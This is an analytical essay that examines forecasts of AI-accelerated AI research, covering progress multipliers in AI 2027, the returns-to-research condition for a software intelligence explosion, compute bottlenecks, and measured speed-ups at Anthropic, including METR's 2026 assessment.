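The formula for labour uplift includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of research work. At zero, it can't replace any, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Applying Kwa's formulas to the hundredfold gain in coding speed from *AI 2027*, with coding as half the work, gives these results:

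| Elasticity of substitution | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 19 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 6.5 |

A multiplier of 5 is therefore possible, but only if code can replace other work fairly easily. Kwa argues that the elasticity of substitution between the two is not zero. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code, yet Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. Some of that code may be verbose or of little use, so this argument is not conclusive. Kwa considers an elasticity of at least 0.5 reasonable.

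The eightfold increase is little help in choosing between the other rows, because it happens to imply a labour uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. The rows diverge only when coding becomes much faster. Today's productivity figures therefore leave the multiplier of a superhuman coder uncertain by a factor of about three, even if Greenblatt's exponent is right.

Employees' estimates of their productivity make it even easier to confuse the two quantities. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguishes how much faster people complete tasks from how much more value they produce. AI can raise speed more than value by making someone very fast at tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model at Anthropic rated themselves about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising at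 only 1.9 times their earlier rate.

The progress multiplier also differs from the overall speed-up of AI progress because it leaves out growth in computing power. If software and computing power each contribute half of current progress, and software improves five times as fast while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 times as fast.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a threefold speed-up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that eight experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 8%. When the question assumed that AI had already beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the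 medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The early deadline kept these numbers down, and the sample was tiny. Still, most of these forecasters did not think that AI this good at research would quickly triple the pace of progress.

### Multipliers beyond coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments. The first method extended the list of savings they had used for coding and gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25.

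The estimate of 26 begins with human researchers working thirty times as fast on the same chips, which leaves each researcher a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at a median of 60% of their usual speed. The estimate uses 40% instead, because research at leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolates to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. The formula used actually gives 26% and a speed-up of nearly 8, but this hardly affects the result. With the original 60%, the speed-up would have been 14.

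They then multiplied by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all of median ability. The authors took the square root of that because real companies already employ some of the best researchers.

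The estimate of 24 comes from the five employees whose direct answers averaged 5. The authors doubled this figure to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied it by the same 2.5. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both methods use the 2.5 factor and each depends on adjustments large enough to change the result substantially.

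For the SIAR, the authors reused an estimate from their eight friends, who had put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at 3.25 times for research taste alone. An SIAR is defined as two such gaps above the best human, so the authors multiplied 25 by 3.25², or about 10, to get 250. A similar calculation for ASI would have given a further factor of 18, but they reduced it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, and arrived at 2,000.

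Surveys of human researchers cannot show whether the scale continues this way above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that it probably does, because a few people are far better at research than their colleagues and their ability shows no sign of approaching a limit. It would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive were about as good as any mind could be. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but a much weaker reason to expect another tenfold gain from the next two steps, and it does not indicate how much work those steps would take.

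### Estimating the human-only years

Lifland thinks the human-only years are the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. To estimate the gap between coder and researcher, the authors considered what the first superhuman coder might lack.

| Case | Probability | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| The coder already has the researcher's skills | 15% | 0 |
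| It needs new training tasks that take no more computing power | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| It needs new training tasks that would take more computing power | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |
| It needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |

In the last case, the authors point to the decade of work that led from AlphaGo to systems that learn games from far less experience. They conclude that human researchers would need years, but not decades, to overcome such an obstacle. They also assume that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would prevent a superhuman coder that year. This assumption makes the cases less pessimistic than they would be for a coder with narrower abilities.

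The 19 years for the next gap come from a formula. The authors assume that AI becomes better at research by a fixed factor each time the total amount of past research doubles. They guess that the field will have done about ten years' worth of research when AI matches a company's median researcher, and that another five years would make it as good as the best. The total would then have grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Since an SIAR is twice as large a step, the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

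15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

Almost all the uncertainty in this result comes from the guess of five years. The authors' 80% interval for that guess runs from 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 human-only years for the next gap if the guess is 1 year and 394 if it is 25, and these results are close to the ends of the published interval for that gap.

### From AI research to everything else

The step to superintelligence uses the same formula, with a guess about distance. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that distance in multiples of the step from SAR to SIAR. They think it takes a little less than one such step to pull equally far ahead of the best people in a whole field, not just those in one company, and about half a step more to extend this superiority from AI research to every other cognitive task. They raised the total to 1.5 steps to allow for diminishing returns, with an 80% interval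 from 0.3 to 7.5.

By the time an SIAR arrives, the total stock of research is 33.75 years, and each full step multiplies it by 2.25. The calculation for 1.5 steps is:

33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75 = about 80 years

The simulation also varies the earlier estimates, so its median is 95. The formula makes the result extremely sensitive to the distance. Humans would need about 9 years if the distance is 0.3 steps and almost 15,000 years if it is 7.5. If the earlier gaps also prove difficult, the estimate can reach a million years or more. The authors think this upper end is probably too high. Even after they divide by the very large multipliers, their 80% interval for the calendar time runs from about four days to more than a century.

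The half step is the only part of the calculation that covers the move from AI research to law, medicine, management and everything else. At the start of the gap, it corresponds to about 17 human-only years, which a multiplier of 250 reduces to 25 days. The stated reason is that many research skills would carry over to other fields, especially if companies trained the AI in environments designed to teach general skills. That may be true of planning or noticing one's own mistakes. But the multiplier measures how quickly AI can improve software on a fixed supply of chips, not how quickly it could learn things that depend on months of dealing with patients or customers.

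*AI 2027* therefore explains the start of its jump much better than the end. For a superhuman coder, it names specific savings and gives a reason for each, even if their combined size is uncertain. For a superhuman researcher, it relies on survey answers from a few people. For the last step, it offers only a definition, a formula and a guess that skills will transfer. Someone could accept that automated coding will make AI research several times faster and still have no view on whether superintelligence would follow within months.

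The authors defend using judgement here much as they did for the date of the superhuman coder, by pointing to the lack of evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original calculation, adds that experts disagree widely and that most have not thought about the question in depth. Writing the guesses as numbers lets readers see which ones matter and replace those they reject.

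The newer model includes growth in computing power and estimates the improvement of research taste from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. With Lifland's numbers, it gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *AI 2027*. After considering factors outside the model, he estimated a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. The AI Futures Project still describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speeds than for the date of automated coding, and thinks that, for now, disputes about how to model a takeoff matter more than better parameter estimates.

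## Whether faster research can keep accelerating itself

Automating AI research could give progress a one-time boost, or it could make progress keep accelerating. Better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement also leaves fewer easy ones to find. If the first effect is stronger, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware.

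### The condition for acceleration

Most models of this process use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here *A* is software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = R^λ / A^β

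The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve halves each time efficiency doubles. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. For efficiency A to grow at a steady rate, research effort R has to increase fast enough that R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to software research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

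Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* exceeds 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this ratio is 87% at r = 1.2 and 115% at r = 0.8. The table gives the total time in multiples of the first doubling.

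| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | Never | 7.7 |

The last column reaches infinity at a finite date for the same reason the accelerating time-horizon curve in *AI 2027* does, but real software would hit its physical limits first. The acceleration also depends on β. It is much gentler at r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, where each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

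A feedback loop below the threshold of *r* = 1 can still produce very fast progress for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Progress would jump before the feedback had any effect. Suppose software efficiency now triples every year, doubling every 7.6 months, and automation immediately makes this ten times faster. A thousandfold gain would then take 4.4 months at *r* = 1.2 and about 15 months at *r* = 0.8, compared with more than six years at today's pace. At *r* = 0.8, progress would slow to today's pace only after a gain of about 100,000 times. Over the first thousandfold gain, the size of the initial boost therefore matters at least as much as whether *r* is above or below 1.

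### Estimates of the returns to research

Estimating *r* requires good measurements of both research effort and its results, which very few fields have. Computer chess is one of the few, because developers of the open-source program Stockfish test each proposed change, which provides a record of their effort, and estimate how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those improvements into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The corresponding 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which includes the threshold.

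Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of returns to research was above 1 in all four fields, but none was significantly above 1. Each estimate relied on a single average growth rate for the software and a count of people publishing in the field, and Epoch AI gives more weight to its chess result. Published estimates for the American economy as a whole are about 0.25 to 0.32. Software research seems to have much better returns than research in general, but that isn't enough to show that an explosion would happen.

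The threshold of 1 also applies exactly only if *A* measures how efficiently AI uses compute when it runs, because greater efficiency lets developers run more copies on the same hardware. The computer vision data measure how little compute developers need to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how few examples a model needs to learn. Either could improve without increasing the number of AI researchers that developers can run.

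Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models using two measures of research effort. The first, a count of published papers, gave their highest estimate, with a 90% interval entirely above 1. The second combined OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, with its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. With software efficiency tripling every year, the second measure gives an *r* of about 0.96.

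Both measures leave out some of the research that contributed to language models. For example, language models use a design feature called residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research that isn't fully counted in either language papers or OpenAI's budget. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, though reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

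The equation may not hold when research effort grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite team would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries must come before others. It also treats better AI as more workers, although infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be of little use to a research team, and a few exceptionally good researchers might be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. Forethought's later model, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, raises its estimates to allow for gains in ability, but still expresses those gains as numbers of parallel workers.

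### When experiments run short

Adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill model this limit with a standard formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour. With *K* fixed, eight times as many AI researchers only double research effort. In this model, the original estimate of *r* must be divided by three, and the feedback loop accelerates only if the result exceeds 1. The original estimate would therefore have to exceed 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are lower than that.

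Cobb–Douglas still lets unlimited labour produce unlimited research. A more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), can make labour a weaker substitute for computing power. With equal weights, it is:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If both inputs start at 1, *R* also starts at 1. When ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while the other input stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and *R* approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 at ρ = −1 and 2⁴, or 16, at ρ = −0.25. Cobb–Douglas is the special case where ρ is zero.

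| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up in software progress to a ceiling of about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Raising the weight on computing power from a half to two-thirds also lowers the ceiling, from 16 to 5 at ρ = −0.25 and from 2 to 1.5 at ρ = −1.

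Near the ceiling, better AI hardly increases research effort, while discoveries keep getting harder, so growth slows whatever the value of *r*. But a company that reached 16 times the normal pace would make a year's progress in 23 days, and could make a lot of progress before growth slowed. A small negative ρ therefore limits how long an explosion can last without ruling one out, though at ρ = −1 any explosion would be small.

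Attempts to measure ρ have given contradictory answers. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the result inconclusive. Computing power looks like a good substitute for labour if it means the number of operations, but like a necessary complement if it means the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models.

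The same spending can support both answers. For example, a company spends equal amounts on computing power and researchers. The price of an operation then halves while salaries stay the same, and the company responds by spending twice as much on computing power as on researchers. It now buys four times as many operations per researcher. This implies an elasticity of 2, which means that the inputs replace each other easily and there is no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. But if the largest models have also grown to need four times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs twice as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, and extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

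History gives some reason to doubt a very strict bottleneck. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, so if research needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, adding more of one should be almost useless by now. This argument works well against a bottleneck in computing operations, but less well against one in large experiments, because those have grown in size along with the supply of chips.

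The choice between the two measures depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports in a guest post for Epoch AI that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from Gundlach and others, who found that better pretraining algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

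Their paper includes an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until the company gets more chips. This would end a software explosion however clever the AI researchers were. A plausible reply is that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. Researchers with a fixed supply would have a reason to look for different algorithms, as some academic laboratories already do.

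### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model treats coding and research taste separately, partly because chips limit them differently. Faster coding leaves more experiments waiting for chips, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The model has three stages. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend until an Automated Coder (AC) arrives, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Slower growth in chips and staff can slow the trend, while AI's help with research can speed it up, as can each doubling of the time horizon being easier than the last. The second stage runs from the AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research and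 approaches the limits of what intelligence can achieve.

Most of the fast takeoffs in the simulation depend on what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. After full automation, improvements in research taste would make each doubling of the AI R&D progress multiplier take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. For this to happen, taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the *r* > 1 condition applied to the quality of research instead of the number of researchers.

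With Lifland's median inputs, faster research does not keep accelerating itself. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so the fifth takes about twice as long as the first. In the original *AI 2027* model, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the last. The new result is far from certain, since the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations and shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027* in 17%. Even if better research taste alone can't keep shortening the doublings, a takeoff can continue, because growth in chips and further gains from coding also contribute to progress.

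In the explosion stage, most of the difference comes from how quickly research taste improves. The estimate of that rate still relies on an analogy with AI's past progress in other fields. This is better than guessing how many years humans alone would need, but how quickly AI went from average to excellent at chess may be a poor guide to how quickly it would do so in AI research.

The new model also gives a later date for automated coding. With Lifland's median inputs, the original time-horizon method gave a date for a superhuman coder (SC) of January 2027 with superexponential horizon growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gives December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference as follows.

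| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting an error about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the extra growth fades. Suppose λ = β = 1 and human effort grows just fast enough to triple efficiency every year. If AI then permanently doubles research effort, after one year the company is about five and a half months ahead of where it would have been without AI. The old model would have put it twelve months ahead.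 The lead never exceeds 7.6 months, which is how long efficiency takes to double without AI. Efficiency can stay on a faster trend only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

The rest of the two-year delay comes from smaller speed-ups before the SC, partly because the old code had overstated them. Little of the delay came from new evidence about AI, with the slower growth of 80% time horizons accounting for only 0.6 years. The project's 2026 updates brought the dates forward again, so the December 2025 date is no longer its forecast, but the corrections to the model's structure still apply.

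In the model, an early superhuman coder (SC) tends to be followed by a fast takeoff, because parameter values that make automation effective before the SC tend to make it effective afterwards too. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, since a late SC could also be followed by a fast takeoff. Companies will have far more chips by then, and the first methods to reach the SC may use them inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement.

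### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already crossed the threshold. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. In their model, better algorithms raise AI capability, and more capable AI finds more algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the condition is:

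r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

They estimate *r* by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. For the last link, they use the historical relation between computing power and the ECI, assuming that multiplying software efficiency helps as much as multiplying computing power by the same factor. Under this assumption, the ECI rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The loop is therefore self-sustaining only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

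The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the economists think even that is very likely an overestimate. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to cross the threshold over the same period.

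A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, each improvement in efficiency leads to a series of further ones, each a little over half the size of the last. In the long run, efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would from outside inputs alone. The faster trend that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 is therefore compatible with a loop that would die out if the company stopped adding chips and people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "recursive reproduction number", which works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Capability charts alone can't show which side of the threshold AI is on, because improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without compounding.

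The conclusion is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Published estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold for all methods together, and companies don't reveal what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI. The first row below shows the economists' calculation, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Assumption | r | Gain per ECI point needed |
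|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency triples, but a tenth of spending goes on running AI researchers and that input grows 100-fold a year | 0.8 | 20% |

The third row reverses the conclusion, because 9% is above 7%. The fourth row makes the threshold harder to reach, and it is plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster than before, the resulting progress looks less impressive relative to the effort.

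The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, whereas the condition depends on the return from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect this return to be rising, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Users of Anthropic's best internal model later claimed a twelvefold productivity gain, up from fourfold. If that increase was real and the models were less than seven points apart, the return averaged more than 15% per point. Self-ratings are too unreliable to establish that, and labour uplift overstates the gain in total research effort.

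The paper's formulas also allow a more pessimistic estimate. If more capable AI counts only as a larger number of AI researchers, the gain in research effort per ECI point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI if the factor is 0.3, and even the whole budget would not be quite enough if it is 0.15. However, the factor comes from two old studies of different tasks and leaves out the effect of making AI cheaper to run.

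Cheaper AI adds a second loop, since a company can run more AI researchers for the same money, and together the two loops could cross the threshold even if neither could alone. The second loop currently looks weak. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human improvements cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. A hundred more of these robots would not help with the high branches, though a more capable one might. The test followed a single agent run on one task, so it is weak evidence about future models.

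Growth might also come in spurts. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, overall efficiency only about doubles. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms instead of researchers' time. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. AI is likely to help first where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and later with new model designs. For similar reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to coding, mathematics and other checkable work than to include the broader abilities the economy needs.

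In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how more capable AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. AI companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best way to test whether computing power is a bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and chips, but that is expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

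## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Any estimate of the feedback loop depends on how much more research people get done with today's AI. In 2025, the best-designed measurement of this kind found that AI made skilled programmers slower.

### Trials with experienced developers

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers brought 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. They expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

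The measured slowdown is now out of date. The models were weak by current standards, and people who already know a codebase well have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't. The mistaken self-assessment is more useful evidence today, because these professionals were judging their own work soon after doing it and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

By February 2026, METR had results from a follow-up. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the study design no longer measured them reliably. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.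 Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI, the trial covers seven tasks and measures a saving of only 7%. This bias grows as AI improves, because people have more reason to avoid working without it.

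### Code output and what employees report

Without a working trial, researchers have had to infer the speed-up from what people produce. In July 2026, Kwa used his formula to infer a labour uplift of 2.83 at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in merged code. He also claimed that the uplift from coding agents was above 2 in every model he tried.

That claim assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If only half of the code is useful by the old standard, the gain is fourfold and the formula gives exactly 2. If only a quarter is useful, the gain is twofold and the formula gives 1.4. One reader of Kwa's note suggested that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team may find good ones about as often as before.

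Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that, on one straightforward reading, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. He considered that very unlikely and guessed, with little confidence, that the true multiplier was about 1.55.

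In October, users of the best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these numbers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people had answered informal Slack polls with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor.

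Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a rough idea of how much less the company would gain. The last column below assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress and that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Kwa's inference from code output | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
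| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Staff using the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

A self-rating of 12 therefore conflicts less than it seems to with a company's models improving about twice as fast as before. But the table doesn't show which row is right. The rows cover almost the whole range from AI having little effect to AI more than doubling the pace, and the 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about the lower three.

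### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure, the share of its research and development that Claude leads. The company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Humans still supervise that work, as podcast host Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

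The share rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work was probably the easiest to automate, so the share may not keep rising at the same rate. The share is less informative about speed. If humans no longer spent any time on the 26%, and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much.

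Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports issued with new models, instead compare how steeply scores rise on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) before and after a chosen date. When few models come after that date, the result depends heavily on which date is chosen. In the analysis for Mythos Preview, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave growth of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, a factor of 1.9. Placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 15.7 before and 67.4 after, a factor of 4.3. Data from more models has since narrowed the range. The card for Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7.

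OpenAI wants an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, but its models have improved slowly on real research tasks from its own staff. Naam counts this slow progress as evidence against a general acceleration. His objection is a good one against anybody who treats rising benchmark scores as proof that AI can do research alone. It is weaker against the claim that AI helps researchers, because a person who uses AI to write code and try out ideas can work much faster even if the AI never completes a project reliably.

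An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, shows the same division of labour. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases can't establish a success rate. Still, the agents resemble Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, because they could build everything the research needed but didn't produce a result that an expert accepted.

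### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, outsiders had only company figures and small experiments like these. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staffing, agent spending and the scores of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with the two people METR thought knew most about measuring acceleration at the company. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

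METR had reason to expect little speed-up, because research has diminishing returns and relies on computing power, so doubling its overall pace would take a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed with one another, and people have often confused the two ranges given with the estimate.

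The narrower range, from 1.5 to 2.8, is the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-fold growth in AECI scores. The wider range is METR's informal judgement based on everything it saw. METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range also reflects doubts that a regression can't quantify, such as whether the index measures the right thing.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own card for Haiku 5.5 because METR could include three newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. Most of METR's alternative analyses also gave results near 2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes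 models from other companies.

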